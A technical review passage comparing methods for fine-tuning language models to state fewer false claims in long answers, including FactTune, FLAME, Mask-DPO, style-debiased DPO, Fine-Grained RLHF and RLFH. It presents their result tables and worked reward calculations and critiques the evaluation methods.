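The biography gives the year as 1931, but its score comes from the group of answers giving 1934. Correcting the year to 1934 would lead to the same question and the same score of 0.60, so the method can't favour the right year over the wrong one when two biographies are otherwise identical. It can favour biographies that keep to subjects on which the model's answers are consistent. Tian and colleagues state this aim in the published version, where they treat an answer as a set of queries to the model's knowledge and try to encourage queries likely to produce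 correct claims.

This works to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are correct. A misconception the model repeats all 20 times gets a perfect score. The published version also tests FactTune-EC ("expected confidence"), which sums the squares of the group shares. In the Varga example, this gives 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The two confidence scores performed about equally well.

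The wording of the question also affects a claim's score. From the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, GPT-3.5 should produce "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question is only "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the model might split its answers between the cello and basketball, and the ambiguity would lower the claim's score. Medical claims have a different problem. Some of the sample questions that guide GPT-3.5 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the symptoms of breast cancer include a lump. If an answer lists a false symptom and the model replies "no" 20 times, the false claim scores 1.0. This may be one reason FactTune-MC gained less on medical questions than on biographies.

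The signal needs no reference documents, but computing it takes many model calls. At about 20 claims per biography, the training set yields some 59,000 questions and 1.2 million sampled replies. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), a later paper on a confidence-based method, left FactTune out of its comparisons partly because running it on LongFact would have taken two million calls to GPT-3.5.

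### Results on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues compared FactTune with the SFT model and with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. They also tested the SFT model with two methods that change how a trained model generates text. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct claims. They used FActScore labels to find this direction. DoLa chooses the next word by contrasting the predictions of different layers of the network.

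The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer about new people and medical conditions, as measured by FActScore, with precision in brackets. For medical questions, a claim counts as correct only if GPT-3.5 also rates it as relevant.

| Base model | Method | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Medical: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | SFT | 13.78 / 12.16 (56.8%) | 10.75 / 6.31 (63.0%) |
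| Llama-1 | ITI | 11.67 / 6.69 (66.9%) | 8.91 / 5.16 (63.3%) |
| Llama-1 | DoLa | 11.75 / 3.84 (75.4%) | 8.03 / 5.91 (57.6%) |
| Llama-1 | FactTune-FS | 14.81 / 3.75 (81.2%) | 10.88 / 4.50 (70.7%) |
| Llama-1 | FactTune-MC | 10.59 / 2.94 (78.3%) | 12.31 / 6.88 (64.2%) |
| Llama-2 | SFT | 12.19 / 5.19 (70.1%) | 11.75 / 6.75 (63.5%) |
| Llama-2 | Chat | 19.03 / 6.41 (74.8%) | 9.63 / 5.50 (63.6%) |
| Llama-2 | ITI | 18.50 / 5.75 (76.0%) | 10.97 / 4.06 (73.0%) |
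| Llama-2 | DoLa | 13.41 / 5.84 (69.6%) | 9.72 / 4.38 (69.0%) |
| Llama-2 | FactTune-FS | 17.06 / 2.00 (89.5%) | 12.53 / 3.47 (78.3%) |
| Llama-2 | FactTune-MC | 11.31 / 2.06 (84.6%) | 11.41 / 4.80 (70.4%) |

FactTune-FS had the highest precision in every comparison. It was also the only method that produced more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than the SFT model, and it did so for both base models and both kinds of question. FactTune-MC reduced errors in biographies about as much, but its biographies contained fewer correct claims.

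The headline result, a reduction in the error rate of 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions, compares FactTune-FS on Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat. The error rate is one minus the precision, so

$$\frac{0.252-0.105}{0.252}=58\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.364-0.217}{0.364}=40\%$$

The number of errors per biography fell further, by 69%, because FactTune's biographies also contained fewer claims in total (19.1, compared with 25.4 for Llama-2-Chat). They had two fewer correct claims.

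Each average in the table probably comes from only about 32 answers, since nearly all of them are multiples of 1/32. The main result held up well in the published version, which uses larger test sets of 125 people and 100 medical questions. FactTune-FS reached 88.0% on biographies, compared with 77.4% for Llama-2-Chat, and 80.9% on medical questions, compared with 61.9%. It therefore reduced the error rate by 47% on biographies and 50% on medical questions. (The abstract gives 53% for biographies, which doesn't match the paper's table.)

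The biography result for FactTune-MC was not as strong in the published version. In the preprint, its precision on Llama-2 was almost ten points higher than Llama-2-Chat's. In the published version, its precision was 78.3%, less than one point higher than Llama-2-Chat's, and its biographies averaged 11.7 correct claims, compared with 21.4 for Llama-2-Chat. Its precision was still well above the SFT model's 68.7%.

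A model can raise its precision by making fewer claims, even if it gets no better at choosing them. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on its own biographies after deleting some of the claims. Deleting claims at random raised precision from 29.6% to 53.4%. Deleting the claims that an automatic checker found unsupported, while keeping the length the same, raised it to 69.5%. More than half of the improvement therefore required no information about which claims were true, while biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 12 and refusals became more common. FactTune has no random-deletion control, so brevity could explain part of FactTune-MC's gain on biographies. It can't explain FactTune-FS's gain over the SFT model on Llama-2, where the average biography grew from 17.4 claims to 19.1.

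In the published version, adding the decoding method DoLa to FactTune-FS raised precision by two to four points in three of four cases and lowered it slightly in the fourth.

### Why simple string matching beat GPT-3.5

Tian and colleagues tried two rules for deciding which of the replies sampled in FactTune-MC agree. One ignores common words such as "the" and counts two replies as equal only if their remaining words are the same. The other uses GPT-3.5 to judge whether two replies mean the same thing, which should be more accurate because it can match answers such as "Paris" and "Paris, France".

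The table shows the precision of Llama-1 after training on each set of preferences, with 12 replies per question instead of 20. Entropy, the alternative to the share of the largest group, measures how widely the replies are spread over the groups.

| Confidence score | Matching rule | Biographies | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | String matching | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Largest group | GPT-3.5 | 79.4% | 66.8% |
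| Entropy | String matching | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| Entropy | GPT-3.5 | 77.8% | 66.1% |

String matching gave higher precision all four times. Tian and colleagues suspect that its errors all go in one direction, while GPT-3.5 sometimes merges replies that differ and sometimes separates replies that agree. A preference pair depends only on which of two scores is higher. If a rule makes every answer look somewhat less certain than it is, the ranking may survive, whereas errors in both directions scramble it even if they average out to zero. (Their text has string matching understating the entropy. Splitting equivalent replies into separate groups would overstate it, but the argument works either way.)

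The evidence for this explanation is thin. One of the four differences is only half a point, and with the largest-group score, biographies from the model trained with GPT-3.5 matching contained more correct claims (13.7 against 12.2). The published version omits the comparison. The more general point that a consistent bias harms preference data less than random error doesn't depend on this experiment, because it follows from how the pairs work.

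A cheaper way to obtain the claims is to resample the names and other entities in the original text instead of using GPT-3.5 to generate claims and questions. In the published version of the paper, this lowered biography precision from 81.9% to 74.2% and medical precision from 66.8% to 60.5%.

### The human check

FactTune-FS is trained using FActScore, and the main results also use FActScore to evaluate it, so a model that had only learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes would score well too. Tian and colleagues therefore hired people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to check answers from the Llama-1 versions of SFT and FactTune-FS. Each person received the prompt, the answer and the title of a Wikipedia article, then counted the total number of facts and the number that were incorrect. According to the published version, the check covered 25 answers per model.

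| Questions | Judge | SFT | FactTune-FS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 0.582 | 0.846 | 26.4 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 0.669 | 0.921 | 25.2 |
| Medical | People | 0.662 | 0.838 | 17.6 |
| Medical | FActScore | 0.534 | 0.806 | 27.2 |

On biographies, FActScore rated both models about eight points higher than the human raters did, so both methods show about the same gain. On medical questions, it rated the SFT model 13 points lower than the human raters did but FactTune-FS only three points lower, so about a third of the gain it reported didn't appear in the human ratings. The training may have taught the model to phrase medical claims in ways that FActScore is more likely to mark as correct, though with so few answers the difference could also be chance.

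The check makes it very unlikely that the whole improvement consists of answers that fool the verifier but that a person would reject. GPT-4's error counts support the same conclusion, as they correlated closely with FActScore's across the two tasks and three models (SFT, FactTune-FS and FactTune-MC).

The size of the real gain is much less certain. The gain measured by FActScore was 27 points in the medical sample that people checked, but eight points in the main results for the same two models. The human check also did not cover Llama-2 or FactTune-MC. Wording may have influenced the raters, since FactTune-FS's answers are more direct than the SFT model's, and Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive text.

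The human judges and FActScore also both relied on Wikipedia. Both would therefore have recorded an improvement if training had favoured true claims that Wikipedia contains over true claims that it lacks. The choice of source can have a large effect on scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same biographies from several later models using web search and then using only the subject's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote full answers, and it moved two methods from below the untrained model to above it.

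The human check also did not measure relevance, because Tian and colleagues had found that essentially every claim in their biographies was about the right person. That was reasonable for famous people. But on a set that includes many obscure names, Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in roughly two fifths of the biographies, such as general remarks about garden design instead of facts about a particular garden designer.

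### A drier style

After training, the answers used simpler, more direct sentences, with fewer casual phrases and less storytelling. GPT-4 judged FactTune-FS less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 questions for Llama-1 and on 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. The facts could also come in an odd order. A sample biography of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani starts with his company and fortune before covering his birth and parents.

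In the published version, GPT-4 compared the fluency of each method with that of the SFT model on 100 samples. It preferred FactTune-FS in only 33% of cases, but FactTune-MC in 75% and FactTune-EC in 80%. Training for factuality therefore doesn't always reduce fluency. FactTune-FS may have lost fluency because FActScore rewards a bare list of checkable claims as much as a connected account, though this doesn't explain why training with the confidence scores, which also average over claims, improved fluency.

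A sample biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig shows the remaining weaknesses. The FactTune-FS version lists *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice, once as acting roles and once as films she wrote and directed. It also credits her with a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

### Limits of the evidence

All the models had 7 billion parameters. The largest gains came from training a base model on one narrow task. The gains were smaller when FactTune-FS started from Llama-2-Chat, which is closer to how developers would use the method. In the published version of the paper, biography precision rose from 77.4% to 82.1% and medical precision from 61.9% to 66.7%, reducing the error rates by 21% and 13%.

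The main test questions were also in-domain, with the same kinds of request as in training but about new people and conditions. For the published version, Tian and colleagues added a test of distribution shift, in which they trained Llama-2-Chat on one dataset and tested it on the other.

| Training of Llama-2-Chat | Biographies | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.4% | 61.9% |
| No further training, with DoLa | 79.3% | 62.4% |
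| FactTune-FS on the other dataset | 79.6% | 63.5% |
| FactTune-FS on the same dataset | 82.1% | 66.7% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that factuality tuning generalizes across datasets. Tuning did help across datasets, but only about half of the gain carried over to biographies and a third to medical questions. Errors per medical answer hardly changed (6.69 before and 6.66 after), so the improvement there came from additional correct claims. DoLa, which needs no training, did almost as well.

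Other experiments found larger transfer. When Gu and colleagues used FactTune as a baseline for Mask-DPO, it raised the biography precision of the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.3% to 38.0%, although the training set did not overlap with the biography questions. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* used supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers instead of preference pairs. Training Mistral-7B on biographies raised its precision on medical terms from 34.6% to 53.6%, compared with 68.8% when it was trained on medical terms. But the biography-trained model's medical answers also shrank from 66 claims to 24, so some of what transferred was probably a tendency to give shorter answers.

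Amatya and colleagues independently trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five later methods and evaluated them all in the same way. The only significant improvements over the model without this training were an artifact of one-sentence answers and a gain of less than two points on one filtered score. FactTune was not among the five, and the experiments used smaller training budgets than the original papers and one run per method, so they don't refute FactTune's results. But they give further reason not to assume that gains measured with one evaluator, on one kind of question, will reappear with a different evaluator or kind of question.

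## FLAME: where the preferred and dispreferred answers should come from

FactTune builds its preference pairs from answers that a model wrote from memory, so even the preferred answers contain errors. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the model read relevant Wikipedia passages before writing the preferred answers. These answers were more accurate, but training on them made the model much less accurate. The researchers then designed a training recipe for general assistants, which have to tell stories and give advice as well as state facts.

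### The pilot experiment

The pilot used Llama-2-7B to write biographies, with 500 people for training and the 183 people from FActScore's human-labelled set for testing. Five of the 500 served as examples in the prompt. The model wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495, then ten more with retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The trained models had no passages at test time.

| Training | Precision | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
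|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with Wikipedia passages in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted answers | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own answers ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-assisted answers preferred to own answers | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Ranking the model's own answers gave a modest gain. Preferring the retrieval-assisted answers produced 59% more errors than no training, and fewer correct claims. Most of the damage came from DPO, since SFT on the same answers scored only about two points lower than SFT on the model's own.

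The two DPO runs differ in how they labeled preferences as well as in where the answers came from. One run used FActScore to rank the model's own answers. The other always preferred the retrieval-assisted answer, even if it was less accurate. Some of its labels were therefore wrong, though probably a minority, given the 16-point difference in average precision.

### Sorting instructions and combining two kinds of pair

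The full recipe starts from Llama-2-70B and 3,200 instructions with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. A model classifies each instruction by whether it calls for factual knowledge. For example, a request for a brief history of coffee is fact-based, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon is not. In SFT, ten answers from the pre-trained model replace the human answer to each of the 1,013 fact-based instructions. The pre-trained model generates these answers when prompted with five similar instructions and their human answers as examples. The other 2,187 instructions keep their human answers.

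For DPO, the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions. It grades its own answers from 1 to 5 for how well they follow the instruction, and the answers with the highest and lowest grades form an instruction-following pair. For fact-based instructions, an evaluator also picks the answers with the highest and lowest factual precision to form a factuality pair. Lin and colleagues discard a factuality pair if its instruction-following grades differ by more than 0.5, to prevent an accurate but unhelpful answer from being preferred over a helpful one. The resulting data contains 18,603 instruction-following pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs, and training samples evenly from the two sets.

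The evaluator, which works like FActScore but with ten Wikipedia passages, is weak. Its ranking of answers by number of errors had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with a human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Checking whole sentences instead of claims lowered the correlation to 0.25.

### What each kind of pair does alone

The table compares training recipes for the 70-billion-parameter model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answer to the standard model's on the 805 instructions of Alpaca Eval, a general test of helpfulness. The standard model was trained with SFT on human answers and DPO on instruction-following pairs only. Alpaca Fact is the fact-based part of Alpaca Eval.

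| SFT data | Preference pairs | Win rate | Biography precision | Correct / incorrect claims per biography | Alpaca Fact precision | FAVA precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Human | Instruction-following | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Human | Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0% | 56.4% |
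| FLAME | None | 29.1% | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| FLAME | Instruction-following | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| FLAME | Both | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% | 58.9% |

Training on instruction-following pairs alone made the model far more helpful, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but its biographies grew 22% longer and had eight more errors each. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced errors, but it raised the win rate less and produced slightly fewer correct claims. The complete recipe scored 5.6 points higher than the standard model on biography precision, with more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones. Its win rate of 51.2% is indistinguishable from 50% with only 805 comparisons.

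On biographies, 4.0 of those 5.6 points came from changing the SFT data and 1.6 from adding factuality pairs. The pairs contributed more on the more varied questions, adding 4.8 of the 7.1 points on Alpaca Fact and 3.9 of the 6.0 on FAVA.

None of these models matched the biography precision of the pre-trained Llama-2-70B, which reached 53.1% with a few examples in its prompt, though with only 15.3 correct claims per biography. Lin and colleagues suggest in the published version that this gap reflects a general loss from training models to follow instructions. The loss is much larger in Meta's own Llama-2-70B-Chat, which has a win rate of 66.2% but a biography precision of 33.2%.

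When Lin and colleagues built factuality pairs for every instruction, without sorting the instructions first, biography precision rose by about two points but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. They also tried sorting sentences, having the model skip those that needed no checking, such as "Of course". The model skipped factual sentences too, including one about which computer succeeded the Commodore 64, and biography precision fell by two points. Using every pair with a precision gap of at least 0.2, instead of only the best and worst answers, made little difference.

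Gu and colleagues later applied FLAME's method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a baseline for Mask-DPO. On their test questions, 63.0% of the resulting model's sentences were free of hallucination, compared with 56.8% for FactTune and 49.2% for the original model.

### The sampling test in Mask-DPO

Gu and colleagues also varied the source of the answers in their own method. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs from three sources and tested it on 177 questions about new topics. The sentence counts are totals across all 177 answers, based on ANAH-v2's judgments. The last column gives FActScore results as a second check.

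| Source of the answers in each pair | Sound sentences | Hallucinated sentences | Share sound | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| The model itself | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% | 25.56% |
| Another model, InternLM2-7B | 419.2 | 296.8 | 59.43% | 21.33% |
| The model itself, reading a reference document for preferred answers only | 877 | 1,347 | 39.43% | 16.16% |

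Training on the document-assisted pairs again left the model worse than no training, and the order was the same under both evaluators. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, because Mask-DPO leaves wrongly credited sentences out of the loss. The model therefore learned only from preferred sentences that the evaluator rated as sound.

Answers from another model still helped, but much less than the model's own. Both answers in those pairs came from InternLM2, so their origin didn't distinguish the preferred answer from the dispreferred one. FactTune's Llama-2 models also improved after training on pairs apparently written entirely by Llama-1. Outside answers therefore seem to do the most harm when only one answer in the pair comes from another model.

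The model trained on document-assisted pairs also wrote longer answers, with almost 13 sentences per answer, up from about five before training. Biographies in the FLAME pilot also grew, from 36 claims to 48. The length of the preferred answers alone doesn't explain this growth, because the retrieval-assisted biographies of the test subjects averaged only 34.5 claims.

### Facts the model does not hold

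Lin and colleagues think that training on retrieval-assisted answers teaches the model to state facts it hasn't learned. Suppose a retrieved page names Ilse Varga's doctoral adviser, and the model has stored nothing that would let it produce that name. Training on an answer that includes the name may still teach the model to name the adviser in a botanist's biography, and it would then have to guess the name for the next botanist.

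Later experiments support part of this explanation for supervised fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on short questions, half of which the model could already answer. Accuracy on other facts the model had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the answers it hadn't known. When the model already knew every training answer, accuracy stayed near 96%.

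Kaplan and colleagues found that the cause was mainly interference between similar facts, not a learned habit of guessing. Training on new facts about invented places with realistic names damaged the model's knowledge of real places. Training on a million new facts about random identifiers did almost no damage, although it rewarded answering without knowledge just as much. However, they measured only the loss of old knowledge, so their test wouldn't detect a greater readiness to invent details about obscure people.

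Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested long answers in *Stick to What You Know*. Before fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on human-written answers from Open Assistant, they asked it several questions about each claim and removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently. On 500 entities from many fields, precision rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, while refusals increased from 2 to 55 and the number of supported claims fell by about a quarter. On biographies, precision rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the model refused half of the requests, so the biographies it did write were probably about better-known people.

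In the same experiments, FLAME's fine-tuning step scored 73.0% on the varied entities and 34.0% on biographies, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on human answers. Becker and colleagues note that a model's own answers can contain false claims, and that training on those answers may reinforce the claims. Removing the claims that Wikipedia didn't support raised the two scores to 80.1% and 42.3%. Similarly, in FLAME's pilot, SFT on the model's own answers, without selecting among them, didn't improve on the model without fine-tuning.

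Neither Kaplan's nor Becker's group trained on preference pairs, so the explanation remains untested for DPO. It also doesn't easily explain why the same unfamiliar facts did little harm under SFT in the pilot but a great deal under DPO.

### Answers the model would almost never write

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), which concerns models that describe images, gives a reason specific to DPO. If the preferred answer is extremely unlikely under the reference model, the model can hardly learn it through DPO. Suppose such an answer is 10^40 times less likely than the model's typical answers, and training makes it 10^20 times more likely. Its log-ratio rises by 46, so with β = 0.1 and the dispreferred answer unchanged, the weight that DPO gives the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The pair then has little further effect on training, though the model would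 still almost never write the preferred answer.

This explains why an outside answer might teach the model little, but not why it would do harm. Likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues described, could explain the harm if the lost probability goes to text that is worse than the model's own answers. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report how these probabilities changed.

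The image-description work addresses this by fine-tuning the model on corrected answers before DPO, which makes them less unlikely. The FLAME pilot may already have done something similar, because its retrieval-based DPO run apparently started from the model fine-tuned on retrieval-assisted answers, but the drop still occurred. Relying only on the model's own samples also has a drawback, because a pair can't correct an error that both answers share. If every sampled biography gives Paris as the place where Varga died, the model can't learn from any ranking of them that she died in Linz.

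### Pairs that differ in style

Gu and colleagues suspect that document-assisted pairs fail because the two answers come from different prompts. An answer written with a document may differ from one written without it in length, format and density of detail. DPO reinforces whatever separates preferred from dispreferred answers, and these features may be easier to learn than factual accuracy. Even a model's own samples can differ in length, so Chen and colleagues matched length within their pairs.

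Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, tested the effect of style directly, though they aimed to update a model's knowledge, not to make long answers more accurate. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on texts stating new facts, such as a footballer's change of team. Then they paired a reference answer, always preferred, with the model's own answer, always dispreferred, much as in the FLAME pilot. A judge model classified 85% of the dispreferred answers as factually right and different only in style. The reference answers averaged three words and the model's own averaged seven.

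Standard DPO on these pairs lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%. Yamamoto and Kawahara's alternative keeps the usual direction for pairs with a real factual difference and swaps the preference in the others. If p is the share of pairs with a factual difference, each swapped pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.148, the weight is 0.174. Among 1,000 pairs, 148 push the model towards the reference style with weight 1, and 852 push it away with weight 0.174. These pushes cancel (148 − 852 × 0.174 ≈ 0) if the style difference is the same in every pair. Accuracy rose to 98.2%.

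Two other models showed the same pattern. Qwen3-8B lost 36 points with standard DPO, and 87% of its dispreferred answers were factually right. Gemma4-E2B lost only one point, and 27% of its dispreferred answers were right. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from training models to make correct answers less likely because of their style.

Length is only part of the style difference. On a reading-comprehension test, a version of DPO that corrects only for length raised accuracy from 56.2% to 57.3%, while the style-debiased version reached 59.2%. That advantage is uncertain because the style-debiased result varied by almost two points between training runs. Dropping the pairs that differed only in style brought no clear gain.

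The cancellation also holds only at the start of training. On the questions about changing facts, the average answer grew from 6 words to 272, and many answers repeated one or two sentences over and over. The method would also be hard to apply to biographies, because two long answers rarely agree on every fact, so few pairs would differ only in style.

Results from supervised fine-tuning thus support the knowledge explanation, and results from DPO on short factual questions support the style explanation. No experiment here separates the two explanations for preference pairs of long answers. One could separate them by rewriting the document-assisted answers in the model's usual style while keeping their facts. If DPO on the rewritten pairs still increased hallucination, style could not be the main cause.

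## Fine-Grained RLHF and RLFH: rewards attached to single sentences and statements

FactTune and FLAME give each answer in a preference pair one label, so a true sentence in a rejected answer counts as rejected. Reinforcement learning can instead assign separate rewards to parts of an answer, so that true and false sentences get different signals. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) did this with human labels some months before FactTune. A year later, RLFH replaced the human labels with automatic checks.

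### Three reward models for three sizes of text

In Fine-Grained RLHF, Wu and colleagues train a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error. The relevance model scores sub-sentences, the pieces of a sentence between commas or semicolons. It gives −1 to a piece that is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and +1 to any other piece. The factuality model gives −1 to a sentence with an incorrect or unverifiable fact, and +1 otherwise. The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer, since missing information has no location in the text.

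The questions were factual but ambiguous, and the model received relevant Wikipedia passages with each one. A small model, T5-large, first learned from 1,000 human-written answers and then answered 2,853 more training questions. Fifteen workers marked the errors in one answer to each question. This took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as collecting ordinary preferences among four answers. When two workers labelled the same answer, they seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed on relevance for 83% of sub-sentences and on factuality for 92% of sentences, which is why Wu and colleagues chose those units.

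During training, each reward goes to the last token of the text it judges. Token t receives

$$r_t=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

where R_k is the k-th reward model, w_k is its weight, and T_j^k is the position where its j-th piece of text ends. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

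### One wrong year under both kinds of reward

A shorter biography might read, "Ilse Varga was a botanist from Graz. She took her doctorate in Vienna in 1931. She catalogued the mosses of the eastern Alps." Only the year is wrong. Under the factuality reward alone, the three sentences earn +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. A single reward for the whole biography would give the total, +0.5, at the end of the text.

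Wu and colleagues train with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older kind of method in which a second network, the value model, predicts the reward still to come. PPO updates the language model using the differences between the actual reward and this prediction. Suppose a response has three sentences, each with a 75% chance of being correct, and a correct sentence earns +0.5 while an incorrect one earns −0.5. The value model then predicts 0.25 per sentence and 0.75 in total. If only the second sentence is wrong, a single reward for the whole response is 0.5, which is 0.25 below the prediction. If the value model can't identify which sentence caused the shortfall, training penalizes all three. Per-sentence rewards give differences of +0.25, −0.75 and +0.25, which also add up to −0.25 but show that the error is in the second sentence.

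PPO also passes each surprise back to earlier tokens, because earlier words may have led to it. The surprise shrinks by a factor λ per token. Wu and colleagues' tuning selected λ = 0.99 for the single reward and 0.95 for the fine-grained ones. If every sentence has ten tokens, the last token of each receives these signals:

| Sentence | Reward | Signal with a single reward | Signal with per-sentence rewards |
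|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist from Graz (true) | +0.5 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Doctorate in 1931 (false) | −0.5 | −0.23 | −0.60 |
| Mosses of the Alps (true) | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Training now discourages the false sentence much more strongly than it affects the others. It encourages the third sentence but still somewhat discourages the first, because the false sentence came after it. A value model that could detect the wrong year on its own would produce the same prediction errors from a single reward, so rewards inside the answer are useful mainly because the value model no longer has to learn to detect it.

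### Comparison with one reward per answer

The baseline was ordinary RLHF with a reward model trained on the same workers' preferences. The factuality model classified 81.6% of sentences as error-free after Fine-Grained RLHF, 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 74.9% before either kind of training. That model had also supplied the training rewards, but workers who checked answers to 200 test questions ranked the three systems in the same order. They preferred the fine-grained answer overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and the baseline answer on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

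The rewards in this comparison differ in quality as well as in where they are attached. The preference model matched human choices 57.2% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, though labeling every sentence "no error" would have been correct for about 68% of its training sentences.

An experiment on toxic language better isolates the effect of where rewards are placed. One version of GPT-2 received a single reward at the end of its text, equal to one minus a toxicity score from an existing classifier. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that sentence caused. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant. Average toxicity, taking the worst of four outputs per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards.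 Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, so other training settings also differed somewhat.

### RLFH: the model checks its own statements

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLFH, a method in which the model being trained evaluates its own answers. The current model writes one answer to a question, then splits it into sentences and each sentence into atomic claims. It reads Wikipedia passages retrieved for each claim and labels the claim correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. "Vague" covers claims that the passages can't settle. Finally, the model rates how informative each claim is as part of the answer, from 1 to 5.

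Two formulas turn these labels into rewards, one for each claim and one for each sentence:

$$r_{\text{truth}}=\alpha\, f(\text{label})\,|g(\text{rating})|,\qquad r_{\text{info}}=\beta\log\Big(\mu+\max\big(\epsilon,\textstyle\sum_i g(\text{rating}_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here α and β are weights (this β is not the KL penalty), the sum is over the claims in the sentence, and μ and ε set the lowest possible reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, f is +0.2 for a correct claim, −1.8 for a vague one and −2.2 for a wrong one, while g ranges from −0.1 for the lowest rating to 1.2 for the highest. Multiplying by g increases the penalty for errors in important claims. The informativeness reward is meant to stop the model from refusing most questions or answering very briefly.

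A claim is usually a paraphrase, so its words may not appear together in the answer. RLFH finds the longest common subsequence of the claim and the sentence it came from, which allows gaps between the shared words, and places the truth reward on the token where the match ends. It then uses PPO to train the model on all these rewards.

Suppose all five claims in the three-sentence biography get a rating of 4, for which g is 1. With Llama's settings (α = 1, β = 1.2, μ = 1) and natural logarithms, the second sentence earns +0.2 for Vienna, −2.2 for 1931 and +1.32 for informativeness, for a total of −0.68. The first sentence earns +1.72 and the third +1.03. The penalty is applied at or near the year, whereas a sentence-level reward couldn't separate the year from the city.

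### Results and the granularity test

Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, so the biographies in their tests were out-of-domain. They also varied where they placed the rewards, summing the same feedback over each sentence or over each answer. The table shows factual precision, measured by a FActScore evaluator built on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The average covers HotpotQA, another question set called SQuADv2, and Biography.

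| Model | Placement of rewards | Average precision | Biography precision | Biography requests answered | Correct / incorrect claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No training | 63.9% | 48.7% | 84% | 17.6 / 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Whole answer | 64.7% | 51.6% | 88% | 15.9 / 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence | 66.9% | 52.0% | 92% | 17.1 / 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claim | 68.6% | 55.8% | 79% | 17.3 / 11.0 |
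| Qwen2.5-7B | No training | 63.8% | 46.7% | 73% | 20.9 / 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole answer | 65.1% | 49.3% | 65% | 20.2 / 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence | 65.5% | 50.6% | 64% | 19.7 / 18.4 |
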